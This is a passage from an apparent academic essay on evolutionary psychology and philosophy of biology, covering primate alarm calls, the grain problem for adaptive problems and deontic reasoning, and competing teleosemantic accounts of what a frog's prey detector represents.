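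These monkeys averaged 32 metres from the loudspeaker, compared with about 15 metres in Kenya, and the nearer ones were more likely to take evasive action. Ducheminsky, Henzi and Barrett (2014), in *Responses of vervet monkeys in large troops to terrestrial and aerial predator alarm calls*, suggest that larger groups and greater distances may explain the difference. A monkey that hears a distant alarm has time to look before fleeing. Even so, the link between each call and its matching escape response is looser than the Kenyan study implied.

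About three-quarters of the vervets' reactions to alarm calls in South Africa included a startle. Some monkeys looked towards the loudspeaker after other sounds, such as human shouts and bird calls, but none of them startled. Vervets may therefore have a coarse reaction to any alarm as well as finer ones to particular predators. This makes Griffiths's contrast between people and other animals less clear, because the human experiment measured arousal while the Kenyan one measured action.

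Species also differ in how they divide up the same dangers. Fichtel (2020), in *Monkey Alarm Calling*, notes that bonnet macaques and chacma baboons have no predator-specific alarm calls. Sifakas, a group of lemurs, have a specific call for predators in the air, but for predators on the ground they use general calls that they also give when fighting each other. Wild sifakas and vervets both face predators in the air and on the ground, so a list of their predators would not show how many alarm calls each has. But other differences between their habitats may explain some of the difference in their calls.

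Learning can change how animals respond to a general call. Fichtel describes a semi-captive group of sifakas that faced only aerial predators. When they heard the general call, they looked up and climbed down, as they did for an aerial alarm. Wild sifakas of the same species looked down and climbed up.

### Problems that selection must solve together

In Griffiths's explanation, two responses are developmentally dissociable if a change in development can alter one without altering the other. If every mutation that changes a monkey's reaction to eagles changes its reaction to leopards in the same way, selection can only favour the best compromise between the two reactions. In Griffiths's terms, eagles and leopards are therefore one problem for that monkey.

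A toy example shows what this means. Suppose a monkey is safest on the ground when an eagle attacks and 10 metres up a tree when a leopard does, and that the harm it can expect rises with the square of its distance from the safest height. If the monkey inherits a single height, *h*, to which it goes in either case, and both attacks are equally common, the total harm is:

*h*² + (*h* − 10)²

The total harm is lowest at 5 metres, where it equals 50 and the monkey is poorly protected from both predators. If leopards attack three times as often as eagles, the best height rises to 7.5 metres. In both cases, selection acts on one combined total. Suppose a mutation lets the monkey's height for eagles vary separately from its height for leopards. Selection can then move the eagle height to 0 metres and the leopard height to 10, which reduces the harm to zero.

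The environment still matters, because it determines whether separation is useful. If 10 metres were the safest height in both attacks, the mutation would bring no benefit. The biologist Günter Wagner and others have built models of evolving populations based on a similar idea. In these models, networks of genes become modular because selection favours the ability to change one trait without changing others. An organism with such networks can solve problems separately instead of compromising between them.

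Griffiths suggests that organism and environment together determine how adaptive problems divide, and that this process can repeat. An animal might begin with one reaction to all predators. If attacks from the air and from the ground call for different reactions, a variant that can tell them apart leaves more offspring. Its descendants then face two problems, and selection can work on each. The problem of ground attacks may later split into two, one for snakes and one for cats.

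It isn't circular to say that separate responses make problems separate and that separate problems favour separate responses, because the differences between predators come first. Eagles and leopards attacked differently before any monkey had separate reactions to them, and this difference made separate reactions an advantage. But such differences don't fix the number of problems, because predators differ in countless ways and most of those differences never lead to separate reactions. This is what Griffiths means when he writes that the environment "does not contain any determinate number of separate problems".

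He doesn't claim this is a complete solution. He also mentions that the grain might depend on how much effort it takes to get and process information. An animal would then stop dividing dangers more finely when telling them apart took more effort than it was worth. That effort depends partly on the mind the animal already has, so the organism would still help set the grain.

Griffiths connects the argument to niche construction, the process by which organisms alter the conditions that select them. Some eucalyptus trees encourage bushfires, which preserve islands of dry forest in rainforest regions. Nobody could have found that niche by surveying the region before the trees evolved. The comparison with predators is rather loose, because a monkey's separate reaction to eagles doesn't change the eagles. Alarm calls are a closer match. Once some monkeys give a distinct call for eagles, that call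 becomes part of the other monkeys' environment, and they can benefit from reacting to it.

Griffiths's account makes it hard to count problems exactly, because dissociability comes in degrees. If a mutation changes the reaction to leopards a lot and the reaction to eagles slightly, it is unclear whether the two predators pose one problem or two. The count also depends on the period considered, since two reactions that can't vary separately over a thousand generations may do so over a million if the right mutation appears.

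The evidence on snakes and alarm calls shows how animals respond to predators, but it doesn't directly measure dissociability, which is whether a change in development could alter one response without altering the others. Griffiths notes that one bone in the skull can come from several developmental modules, so a uniform fear reaction could likewise have parts that selection can change separately. In *Evolutionary Psychology, Meet Developmental Neurobiology*, Buller and Hardcastle (2000) accept that adult brains are partly modular but deny that genes specify the modules. If they are right, an adult could have two separate mechanisms even if selection didn't solve two separate problems. A more direct test would be to breed animals for a stronger reaction to one predator and see whether their reactions to others change too.

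### What researchers can still predict

Griffiths accepts that, on his account, psychologists can't work out how the mind divides into modules from a list of ancestral problems drawn up independently of the mind. The less they know about the mind, the less they know about which features of the ancestral environment shaped it, so they have to study both together.

Adaptive hypotheses can still make some predictions, as research on snakes shows. The anthropologist Lynne Isbell began with a known trait, the good eyesight of primates, and proposed that snakes had helped to select for it. In UC Davis' *Why Do We Fear Snakes?*, Isbell explains that early primates rested by day in sunlit trees, where better vision could save them from being eaten. Researchers later found neurons in the thalamus of macaques that respond selectively to pictures of snakes. *Snakes elicit specific neural responses in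 the human infant brain* describes these neurons as the main evidence that primates have dedicated machinery for detecting snakes.

The psychologists Arne Öhman and Susan Mineka went further, arguing that dangers such as snakes had produced a "fear module". *Fast Detector/First Responder* describes this as an independent system of behaviour, bodily reactions and brain circuits, largely insulated from more advanced thought. The experiments support quick detection of snakes but give little reason to think a special way of learning fear comes with it. Thinking about the snakes our ancestors faced led researchers to a real sensitivity, but it didn't reveal which other abilities belonged to the same mechanism.

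Researchers can predict more about how an animal groups dangers if they know what it can do. Fichtel suggests that specific alarm calls evolve where predators require different escapes. Capuchin monkeys, for example, use one class of calls for eagles, humans and unfamiliar monkeys, which they hide or flee from, and another for snakes and ground predators, which they usually mob. This grouping makes sense only in light of how capuchins defend themselves, since sorting dangers by species would hardly put eagles and humans together.

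Griffiths recommends relying more on homology, which is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. Two animals that face the same problem may solve it with quite different mechanisms, whereas mechanisms inherited from one ancestor tend to remain alike even when their uses change. This is why the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux could base an account of human fear largely on research with rats. Homology also helps with the green monkeys. They ignored the model eagle, but their kinship with vervets was a reason to expect an aerial alarm, and they gave one in response to the drone. Homology is less helpful for abilities that people don't clearly share with any other animal, such as reasoning about explicit social rules.

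## Reasoning about social rules: one mechanism or two

In *Adaptation* (1978), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin asked whether the leg is a unit in evolution, with its own function, or whether the unit is the foot, a toe or one bone of a toe. His cautionary example was the human chin. Adult humans resemble young apes in most of their proportions, but apes of any age lack a chin. Biologists tried with little success to explain the chin as an adaptation, and eventually realised that the lower jaw grows in two parts, one that forms the bone and one that holds the teeth. Both shrank during human evolution, but the part that holds the teeth shrank faster, which left the bone jutting out below. On Lewontin's account, selection may have acted on either part, but the chin itself never solved a problem. Being able to see and measure a part of the body therefore doesn't establish that selection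 shaped it as a unit.

Like adaptive problems, mental devices nest inside one another, as do the features inside artificial neural networks. A device for choosing mates might contain one for judging health and belong to a larger system for judging people. Atkinson and Wheeler saw that this nesting undermines an obvious way out of the grain problem, which is to find the device first and use it to fix the grain of the problem. One of the two readings of Sterelny and Griffiths's argument allows this solution. The two-dimensional grain problem is that a psychologist who has found all the devices still has to decide which of them to match with which problem. With three grains of problem and three of device, there are nine ways to pair them.

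The test case is reasoning about what people must, may or must not do, which philosophers call deontic reasoning. Psychologists disagree about whether people evolved one system for it or two.

### Where the theories divide the problem

Cosmides and Tooby (2015), in *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange*, define social exchange as providing a benefit on condition that the recipient provides one in return. Their theory started from a coarse problem and divided it into narrower ones. Help between unrelated people can evolve if those who receive help return it. People who live by such exchanges need to understand conditional offers, such as "I'll share my meat if you share yours", and to notice cheats, who take the benefit without meeting the condition. Cosmides and Tooby therefore predicted a mechanism specialised for detecting cheats.

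As Atkinson and Wheeler note, one could divide the problem further. To deal with cheats, people must remember who cheated, so they must recognise one another, perhaps with separate procedures for faces and voices. The derivation gives no reason to stop dividing at the detection of cheats.

Most of the experiments use the selection task, in which people read a rule of the form "if P, then Q" and choose which of four cards to turn over to see whether anyone has broken it. Each card shows one fact about one person, and the right choices are P and not-Q. For the rule "if you borrow the car, you must fill the tank", these are "borrowed the car" and "did not fill the tank". *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange* (Stone, Cosmides and colleagues, 2002) reports that only 5–30% of people choose correctly when a rule merely describes something, compared with 65–80% when breaking it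 means cheating.

Other psychologists then found that people do just as well with rules about precautions, such as wearing rubber gloves to clear up spilt blood. Clearing up blood isn't a benefit that someone could take without meeting a requirement, so a mechanism for detecting cheats couldn't explain this result. Laurence Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby proposed that a second system evolved for managing hazards.

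The psychologist Denise Cummins proposed a single system for all deontic reasoning and traced it to a different problem, life in a dominance hierarchy. In many primate groups, rank affects access to food and mates. High-ranking animals benefit from spotting those who break the rules, while low-ranking ones benefit from knowing what is forbidden or from breaking rules unseen. Cummins pointed out that people look for violations when they reason about deontic rules but for confirmation when they reason about descriptions. Children show this difference at three or four years old. Monkeys and apes also draw some inferences more readily about rank and kinship than about objects.

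Ermer, Guerin and colleagues (2006), in *Theory of mind broad and narrow*, arranged the proposals as nested classes. The broadest contains all if–then rules. Within it are familiar if–then rules, then deontic rules, then deontic rules that involve costs and benefits. Social contracts, which are the rules of social exchange, and precautions both belong to this last class. Each proposal predicts which abilities brain damage could remove separately:

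| What a single mechanism handles | What damage to it should do |
|---|---|
| All if–then rules | Impair reasoning about descriptions, social contracts and precautions |
| All deontic rules | Impair social contracts and precautions together, but spare descriptions |
| Social contracts only, with another mechanism for precautions | Impair one kind of deontic rule and spare the other |
| One step in social exchange | Impair the detection of cheats, for example, but spare the memory of who cheated |

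Ermer and colleagues cite a 1987 study of people with schizophrenia, who had trouble with logical reasoning but detected cheats normally. This result seems to count against a single mechanism for all if–then rules. But healthy people also find descriptive rules much harder than social ones, and a mild impairment of a general ability might show up only on the harder problems. A fair test needs two kinds of rule that are equally difficult for healthy people.

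### The patient R.M.

Stone and colleagues compared reasoning about social contracts and precautions, which healthy people find about equally easy. Their main subject, R.M., had a bicycle accident in 1974, when he was 25. It damaged his orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes behind the eyes, and the front of both temporal lobes. It also cut off both amygdalae, which are involved in fear and social judgment, from their main source of input. R.M. scored close to average on intelligence tests and volunteered at a hospital five days a week, but his family said that he didn't realise when someone was taking advantage of him.

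He worked through 18 social contracts and 23 precautions. Stone and colleagues had tried each problem on 37 people without brain damage, and they also tested two patients, R.B. and B.G., whose injuries partly overlapped with R.M.'s. The percentages correct were:

| | Precautions | Social contracts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R.M. | 70.0 | 38.9 | 31.1 |
| R.B. | 85.0 | 83.0 | 2.0 |
| B.G. | 100 | 100 | 0 |
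| People without brain damage (average) | 71.0 | 69.8 | 1.2 |

Among the people without brain damage, the difference had a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary) of 11.5 points. R.M.'s difference was (31.1 − 1.2) ÷ 11.5, or about 2.6, standard deviations above their average. He did as well as they did on precautions, so the accident can't have badly damaged a single mechanism that handles all reasoning about both kinds of rule.

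R.M. probably didn't do worse on the social contracts just because they were harder problems. The problems in both sets averaged about 154 words, and the ones he got wrong were not the ones that healthy people found hardest. R.B. had lost more brain tissue than R.M. and still did equally well on both sets, so the amount of damage doesn't explain the difference either.

A more serious alternative is that R.M. could still reason about obligations but had trouble understanding what other people want. Recognising "if you borrow the car, you must fill the tank" as an exchange requires seeing that the borrower wants the car and the owner wants petrol. Understanding a safety rule doesn't require this. R.M. was worse than the other two patients at noticing when someone in a story had said something tactless, and at picking out words for mental states, such as "know" and "imagine". A single mechanism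 for all deontic rules could produce his results if it worked normally but received poor information about other people's minds.

Stone and colleagues reply that damage to either the orbitofrontal cortex or the amygdala alone can impair people's ability to understand other minds, but isn't enough to impair their ability to detect cheats. The results from R.B. and B.G. are weak evidence for this, because both scored nearly perfectly on the tests of understanding other minds. A better comparison would be a patient who understands other people as poorly as R.M. does but can still detect cheats.

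Atkinson and Wheeler describe work by the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs and colleagues, who found that in other patients, damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex, impaired reasoning about social contracts. But R.B. had more orbitofrontal damage than R.M. and still answered 83% of the social contract problems correctly, so it is unclear which damage impairs this reasoning.

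It is also unclear how specific R.M.'s impairment was. His results separate reasoning about social contracts from reasoning about precautions, but Stone and colleagues didn't test whether he had lost everything to do with exchange or only one step in it. The results also don't show that selection built whatever he lost. Brain damage can impair reading but leave speech intact, though writing is far too recent for a reading mechanism to have evolved. Stone and colleagues accept that such results test only whether an ability is independent in adults, whatever its origins. Because R.M.'s accident happened when he was 25, his results can't show whether the two abilities are developmentally dissociable, which is what matters on Griffiths's account.

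### Brain scans and prisoners

A patient with the opposite pattern, who could detect cheats but not neglected precautions, would add the most to R.M.'s results. Stone and colleagues suggested looking among people with damage closer to the middle of the frontal lobes, in areas that are active when someone expects pain. Later studies have mostly taken other approaches.

Fiddick, Spampinato and Grafman (2005), in *Social contracts and precautions activate different neurological systems*, scanned the brains of 12 men and 12 women as they reasoned about both kinds of rule. Ermer and colleagues scanned 20 people and analysed 12, after dropping four for poor performance and four for technical or medical reasons. They showed each person the story containing the rule before the cards, to separate interpreting a rule from looking for violations. Each kind of rule activated some areas that the other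 did not. Parts of the temporal lobes that people use to think about other minds were active when they interpreted social contracts but not when they interpreted precautions.

Separate mechanisms would explain these scans, but so would a single mechanism that needs information about other minds for only one kind of rule. Even two mechanisms in different locations could follow the same procedure, as Griffiths's two identical mail servers do.

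How people respond to accidental violations is more informative. Ermer and colleagues cite experiments in which people were good at detecting deliberate violations of social contracts but not innocent mistakes. When the rule was a precaution, they detected both. This makes sense, since someone who forgets a safety mask is in as much danger as someone who refuses to wear one, whereas an honest mistake doesn't make someone a cheat. The experiments suggest that people look for different things when checking social contracts and precautions. People also do worse on a deontic rule if the action it permits isn't a benefit and the rule isn't a precaution. This is hard to reconcile with Cummins's view, because a single system for all deontic rules should handle these too.

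*Psychopaths Are Impaired in Social Exchange and Precautionary Reasoning* (Ermer and Kiehl, 2010) reports evidence in the other direction from 67 prisoners, some of them psychopaths, who took the selection task. The other prisoners reasoned much like college students, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The logic of a psychopath*, but the psychopaths did worse on both social contracts and precautions.

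Cummins's theory would explain why the two abilities failed together. But psychopaths tend both to cheat and to take reckless risks, so they could have two separate impairments. Losing both abilities is weaker evidence for one mechanism than losing only one is for two, because a broad disorder can easily affect several mechanisms at once.

### Whether anyone has to choose a grain

Atkinson and Wheeler respond to the two-dimensional grain problem by arguing that researchers don't need a single correct grain for either problems or mechanisms. In practice, researchers work both from problems to mechanisms and from mechanisms to problems. Some start with the brain, find that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and part of the temporal lobe work together in social judgment, and then ask what problem could have favoured such a system. A popular answer is the Machiavellian intelligence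 hypothesis, which holds that primates evolved much of their intelligence for competing and forming alliances within groups. One piece of evidence is that species with larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer, relative to the rest of the brain.

Others start from group life and divide it into finer problems, such as choosing allies and detecting cheats. They predict which abilities would solve these problems, then look for those abilities in experiments and in the brain. Each group's results limit what the other can propose. For example, if archaeologists found that human ancestors rarely exchanged anything, a brain system that responds to cheats would need another explanation. Atkinson and Wheeler conclude that accounts at several grains can all be legitimate if they are consistent and fit together.

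They apply this to the dispute about deontic reasoning. Cummins's theory may describe a large system, and Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby's theory may describe two of its parts. Cummins herself has suggested that it might have parts. Dividing the problem of living in a hierarchy into finer problems, and the search for violations into finer abilities, might produce something like separate systems for exchange and hazards.

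R.M.'s results count against a single deontic system with no separable parts. But he could have lost one part of a larger system, as a person can lose a toe without losing the foot. This possibility is a good answer to the common inference, made by Ermer and colleagues, that if social contracts and precautions depend on different mechanisms, every theory that proposes a broader mechanism fails.

But the two sides disagree about more than grain. Cummins holds that deontic reasoning is always social, while Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby think that people also use a deontic system for precautions that involve nobody else, such as carrying water across a desert. Atkinson and Wheeler recognise this disagreement as the main obstacle to reconciling the theories and leave it to experiments to settle. Cummins could explain R.M.'s results by arguing that people handle non-social precautions outside the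 deontic system, but she would then have to explain why people reason so well about them.

The theories also differ on whether rank should affect deontic reasoning. It should if such reasoning evolved for dominance hierarchies, but social contract theory predicts no such effect. Atkinson and Wheeler count a study of monkeys in Cummins's favour. It found that the density of receptors for serotonin, a chemical messenger, in the orbitofrontal cortex varied with rank, and that altering serotonin changed the monkeys' rank and social behaviour. This suggests that rank is related to that part of the brain, but the study didn't test reasoning about rules, so it provides little evidence about how many mechanisms people use for it.

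Cosmides and Tooby also treat the two theories as rivals. They list a system for reasoning about obligations as an alternative to the one they propose. Under that alternative, skill at social exchange would be a by-product of a system that evolved for something else. If Cosmides and Tooby are right about why the skill evolved, Cummins's account of its origin is wrong, even if the larger system she proposes exists.

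### Predictions before and after

The mutual-constraint reply is more useful if it helps researchers predict mechanisms they haven't found yet. Research on deontic rules has a mixed record here. Cosmides and Tooby say their theory predicted patterns of reasoning that nobody had seen before, and it did specify what should count as cheating and which rules should be easy to reason about. But they hadn't predicted that people would also do well with precautions. Atkinson and Wheeler credit that discovery to the psychologists Ken Manktelow and David Over, who had assumed only that people have some basic ability at practical reasoning. The hazard system was proposed afterwards, so evolutionary theory hadn't led researchers to expect two problems where Cosmides and Tooby had described one.

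By proposing two systems, researchers could make the risky prediction that someone might lose one and keep the other, which would be impossible if there were a single system without separable parts. The prediction was useful because they had committed to a grain. If they had said only that accounts at both grains were legitimate, R.M. could have failed on social contracts alone, on precautions alone, or on both without contradicting them. Consistency between grains therefore gives researchers little basis for prediction, at least until someone specifies how the larger system and its parts are connected.

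If one shared component detects that a rule has been broken, and two others determine whether the rule concerns an exchange or a hazard, then damage to the shared component should impair both kinds of reasoning even when the other two components are intact. If the two kinds of reasoning rely on entirely separate systems, only damage that affects both systems should impair both. Psychopaths are impaired at both, which is what a faulty shared component would produce, but researchers would also have to show that the specialised components still work. Atkinson and Wheeler describe how an account combining shared and specialised components might be built, but acknowledge that nobody had yet produced one.

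Even the choice of test problems depends on how people describe a rule. Ermer and colleagues avoided rules like "if you play outside, you must wear your coat", because a mother sees a precaution where her child sees a condition for being allowed out to play. Excluding such rules made the test cleaner, but it also made the two categories look more separate than they are in everyday life.

### The grain of domains

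The dispute about massive modularity depends on distinguishing domain-specific mechanisms, which serve one domain, from domain-general ones, which serve many. In 2001, Wheeler and Atkinson defined a domain as one adaptive problem or a set of suitably related ones, but they had difficulty saying what makes problems suitably related. Exchange and hazards might be related because both involve rules, or unrelated because only exchange involves other people's intentions.

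Atkinson and Wheeler drew a stronger conclusion in *The grain of domains* (2004) than in their 2003 chapter. In a note to the chapter, they said that in many cases no stage of research would yield a definitive answer about whether an ability is domain-specific. In the 2004 paper, they concluded that the grain problem leaves "no way of establishing a principled and robust distinction" between domain-specific and domain-general features. They nevertheless held in both works that evolutionary psychologists can live with the grain problem, and the 2003 chapter shows how, using research on deontic reasoning as the example.

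The 2004 paper also denies, as Egeland later did, that massive modularity follows from Darwin's theory, and adds that the mind could still have both specific and general features. This is slightly hard to reconcile with the loss of a robust distinction between specific and general. If a mechanism for social exchange is specific at one grain and general at another, a mind that looks mixed at one grain may look entirely specialised at a finer or coarser one.

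Researchers can still compare how general mechanisms are without counting adaptive problems. Wheeler and Atkinson pointed out that a desktop computer is more general than a pocket calculator, which is more general than an abacus. Similarly, R.M.'s scores suggest that the ability he lost covers fewer kinds of rule than deontic reasoning as a whole. Researchers can't infer from this that the ability is domain-specific in Tooby and Cosmides's sense, since that depends on whether social exchange is one adaptive problem or several.

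## The frog's prey detector: describing one function from stimulus to survival

Biologists know far more about how a frog catches a fly than psychologists know about how people detect cheaters. Even so, philosophers have argued for decades about how to describe what the frog's visual system evolved to do. They mostly agree on the facts about the frog, which makes it easier to tell disagreements about a mechanism from disagreements about how to describe it.

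A leopard frog hunts by sight. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) notes that the frog will starve if the food around it doesn't move. But the frog will leap at anything that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one, including a dangled piece of meat.

Lettvin and his colleagues recorded signals from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve while using magnets to move objects around inside a metal hemisphere in front of the frog. They found four main kinds of fibre. One kind responds to sharp edges, one to small dark objects with curved outlines, one to moving edges and one to dimming light. The fibres that respond to small dark objects interested them most. When they waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, these fibres did not respond. When they moved a fly-sized object, about 3 millimetres across, over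 the photograph, the fibres responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the fibres stopped responding. NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes* quote their remark that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

The recordings don't show that these fibres trigger the tongue, because the frogs lay still on a cork platform throughout. But the fibres respond to the same things that frogs snap at, and philosophers generally assume that some signal of this kind leads to the snap. Frogs don't eat only flies, though philosophers tend to assume they do for simplicity.

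### One strike, four descriptions

When a fly passes, light from it reaches the frog's retina and the detector responds. The tongue shoots out, the frog swallows and digests the fly, and it becomes slightly more likely to survive and breed. One could describe what the detector evolved to do in at least four ways:

- respond to small, dark, moving things
- detect flies
- obtain food
- contribute to survival

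Responding to a small dark thing, obtaining food and surviving are stages of one causal chain. Such chains are common in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives an example from the philosopher Karen Neander, in which a change in the shape of haemoglobin helps antelopes take up more oxygen. This lets them live on higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer, so they eat better and survive more often. The change spread because it had all of these effects, so a biologist could name any of them as its function.

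"Detect flies" and "respond to small, dark, moving things" describe the same stage but name different properties of the object. These properties usually occurred together where frogs evolved, but a pellet can be small, dark and moving without being a fly, and a resting fly isn't moving.

"Obtain food" can refer either to a later stage, when the frog eats, or to a third property of the passing object, being nutritious. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga separates uncertainty about which stage in the causal path matters from uncertainty about which property of the object matters, and argues that each may need its own solution.

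### Fodor's argument

Suppose that every small, dark, moving thing around ancestral frogs was a fly. Frogs that snapped at flies would then have caught as many flies, and left as many offspring, as frogs that snapped at small, dark, moving things. Fodor argues in *Against Darwinism* that natural selection couldn't have favoured the first kind of frog over the second, because they were the same frogs.

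Biologists nevertheless want to say that selection favoured frogs *for* catching flies, which is a stronger claim than saying which frogs survived. If all the flies are small dark things, then frogs that caught flies survived if and only if frogs that caught small dark things survived. But it doesn't follow that catching flies and catching small dark things were equally the reason selection favoured those frogs.

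Choosing between these reasons requires knowing which frogs would have done well if flies and small dark things had not gone together. Fodor considers whether an intention or a general law about which traits win could settle this. A grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell is selecting for price, even if the zinnias that fetch the best prices also have the largest roots, because price is what she has in mind. But natural selection has no intentions. Fodor also doubts that any such laws exist, since being large helps some animals and harms others, depending on their surroundings and their other traits. He concludes that evolutionary explanations are historical narratives, like the explanation that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because of the mud, and that there is probably no such thing as "selection for".

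Fodor applies the same reasoning to adaptive problems. He asks why burrowing doesn't count as the mole's way of solving the problem of tree-climbing, by ignoring it. He also doubts that anyone would have thought of web-spinning as a problem if there were no spiders. Sterelny and Griffiths similarly thought that psychologists must find a device before they can say which problem it solves. Fodor's argument goes further, implying that even a biologist who has found the device can't say what selection favoured it for.

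Real frogs do sometimes snap at things that aren't food, but this doesn't make the choice any easier. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, shows why with an imaginary creature that grabs orange, round things, most of which are peaches. The same calculation works for a frog. Suppose it snaps at 100 small, dark, moving things, gaining 2 units of fitness from each of 90 flies and losing 1 unit on each of 10 specks of grit:

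| What the detector detects | Correct detections | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, dark, moving things | 90 flies and 10 specks (180 − 10) | None | 170 |
| Flies | 90 flies (180) | 10 specks (−10) | 170 |

The specks count as correct detections under one description and as false alarms under the other, but the frog gains 170 units either way. Measuring how much the detector helped ancestral frogs therefore can't show which description is right.

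### What Sober's distinction can settle

In Sober's sorting toy, the balls that reach the bottom are both small and red, but there is selection *for* smallness alone. If we changed one property at a time, a small blue ball would still reach the bottom, but a large red one would not.

Goode and Griffiths apply the test to the polar bear's thick coat, which is both warm and heavy. Selection would still have favoured a warm coat that was light, but not a heavy coat that was cold. So there was selection for warmth, and the weight was a by-product.

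Neither answer depends on anyone's intention, or on a law that small balls or warm coats always win. Fodor replies in a footnote that the structure of Sober's toy determines which balls get through, so the explanation belongs to mechanics. He adds that the toy would sort a single ball in the same way, whereas Darwinian selection involves competition. Both points are correct, but the first weakens his argument. If a mechanism's structure can determine what would have happened, intentions and general laws of selection aren't the only things that can. Facts about heat loss determine this for the polar bear's coat, and facts about digestion determine it for the frog, which can't live on grit. Sober's distinction therefore seems to answer Fodor's general claim, since only one of two properties may have made a difference even if they always occurred together.

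The distinction is less useful for choosing among descriptions of the frog's detector, because it separates causes from properties that merely accompanied them, and most of the candidates were causes. As Artiga points out, frogs wouldn't have caught flies if the flies hadn't been small, dark and moving, and catching them wouldn't have helped if they hadn't been nutritious. Being a fly as such may be more like being red, since a beetle of the same size and food value would presumably have served just as well. Ruling that out still leaves both the visible features and the nutrition, because the frog needed both.

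Several philosophers tried to choose between descriptions of what the frog detects by asking what frogs would have evolved to detect if small dark things had not been flies. Some answered flies, and others answered food, as flies mattered only because frogs could eat them. Goode and Griffiths objected that this reasoning implies the frog detects "fitness-enhancing things", since food mattered only because it increased fitness. Every detector in every animal would then detect fitness-enhancing things, which is absurd.

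Artiga argues that this reasoning differs from Sober's. Sober imagines a small blue ball but keeps the toy the same, whereas the philosophers who discuss frogs change the prey and also let the frog evolve a different detector. The answer then depends on factors like whether other nutritious animals would have been too fast or too poisonous to catch, which seem irrelevant to what frogs detect now.

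### Is snapping at a pellet a mistake?

Most philosophers who write about the frog want to know what its internal signal represents. Many accept some version of teleosemantics, the theory that what a mental state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. These versions differ on whether the signal is false when a moving pellet causes it. It is false if it represents a fly, but true if it represents a small, dark, moving thing.

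Neander looks for the most specific function of the visual system itself, which is to produce a signal in response to small, dark, moving things. The frog also needs its tongue and gut to feed, but they have their own functions, catching and digesting prey. Neander argues that selection can't have favoured the visual system for responding to food value, because frogs' eyes have never been sensitive to it. When a frog snaps at a pellet, it goes hungry, but its visual system has made no error. Producing the same signal in response to something large and looming would be an error. Frogs with damage to the thalamus do make errors of this sort, and try to catch experimenters' hands and even their own limbs.

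It is hard to see why Neander's description should stop at the moving object. The visual system responds to the object only by responding to a pattern of light on the retina, so one could say that it detects patterns of light. Neander answers that it responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. But it also responds to small dark objects as a means of finding food. She therefore needs one rule to exclude patterns of light and another, about what the eye is sensitive to, to exclude food. Some critics doubt that the two rules are consistent.

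Ruth Millikan starts from the parts of the frog that use the signal. The tongue and its muscles evolved to supply food, and in the past they succeeded when the signal coincided with something a frog could eat. On Millikan's account, the signal therefore represents frog food, and it is false when a pellet causes it, even though every part of the frog is working normally. Neander finds it strange to call this an error, but a detector can work as it should and still give false alarms, so this isn't a serious problem for Millikan. Her approach also explains why the signal doesn't represent the pattern of light on the retina, since that pattern doesn't feed the frog.

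The weakness of this account is that a tongue strike must meet other conditions besides catching food to help the frog. An infected fly or a nearby crow could kill the frog, so perhaps the signal represents uninfected food with no crow around. Neander makes the same point about male hoverflies, which chase females. Only females that were fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs helped the males reproduce, so on this account a male that chased an infertile female would be misrepresenting her as fertile. Millikan replies that a signal can represent only what the visual system can pick up information about, and that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infection. Martínez rejects this reply because the eye does receive such information in a weak sense, since a small, dark, moving thing is more likely than a random object to be uninfected food, while in a stronger sense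 it may receive no information about food at all.

Goode and Griffiths think we don't have to choose a single description of what the frog's prey detector does. A neuroanatomist who wants to explain why certain cells respond should describe it as responding to small, dark, moving things. An ecologist may describe it as detecting flies, and a population geneticist as detecting things that increase fitness. When the frog snaps at a pellet, its cells have responded as usual but it has failed to feed, so whether the snap counts as a mistake depends on what we are trying to explain.

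Artiga objects that this view makes what the frog represents depend on the describer's interests, when teleosemantics was supposed to explain representation as a natural fact about the frog. This is a good objection to the view as a theory of representation, but it doesn't show that any of the explanations is false. Artiga also points out that Goode and Griffiths treat the descriptions as if they were related like "red" and "coloured", which can't conflict because anything red has to be coloured. But a small, dark, moving thing doesn't have to be a fly, and a warm coat doesn't have to increase fitness.

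The second objection matters more for properties than for stages. Goode and Griffiths are right that a detector can help the frog get food by responding to small dark things, so both descriptions can be true even though neither implies the other. But if "detects flies" means that the frog can tell flies from pellets, it conflicts with "responds to anything small, dark and moving".

### Accepting that there is no single answer

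In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (2021), Bergman argues that the frog's signal has no single content and that this is harmless. Philosophers disagree even about what a successful theory should say the frog represents, and Bergman thinks the best explanation is that nothing makes one candidate right and the others wrong. The disagreement is rather weak evidence for this, since people often disagree about questions that have definite answers.

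The view limits the candidates for what the signal represents. It excludes pellets, because snapping at them never helped the frog's ancestors. On every candidate, the signal is true when a fly causes it and false when an experimenter's hand does. When a pellet causes it, the signal is true if it represents a small, dark, moving thing and false if it represents food. If Bergman is right, there is no further fact about whether the frog has made a mistake.

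*Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) sets two standards for such a theory. It should account for how people ordinarily decide what a state represents, and for what they expect representations to do, which is to allow for error, make sense of behaviour and carry information. Bergman earlier compared the frog's signal to vague words such as "tall", but now thinks vagueness is probably a different phenomenon.

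Artiga worries that many unconscious states in the human brain would also lack definite contents, which is hard to reconcile with how cognitive scientists use the idea of representation. Bergman argues that human beliefs can avoid this problem because people reason with them, which makes their contents more definite. That may be true of beliefs, but it doesn't obviously apply to the unconscious states that Artiga has in mind. The indeterminacy does seem harmless for the frog, though, because its behaviour is the same whichever content a philosopher assigns.

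### When two descriptions are rivals

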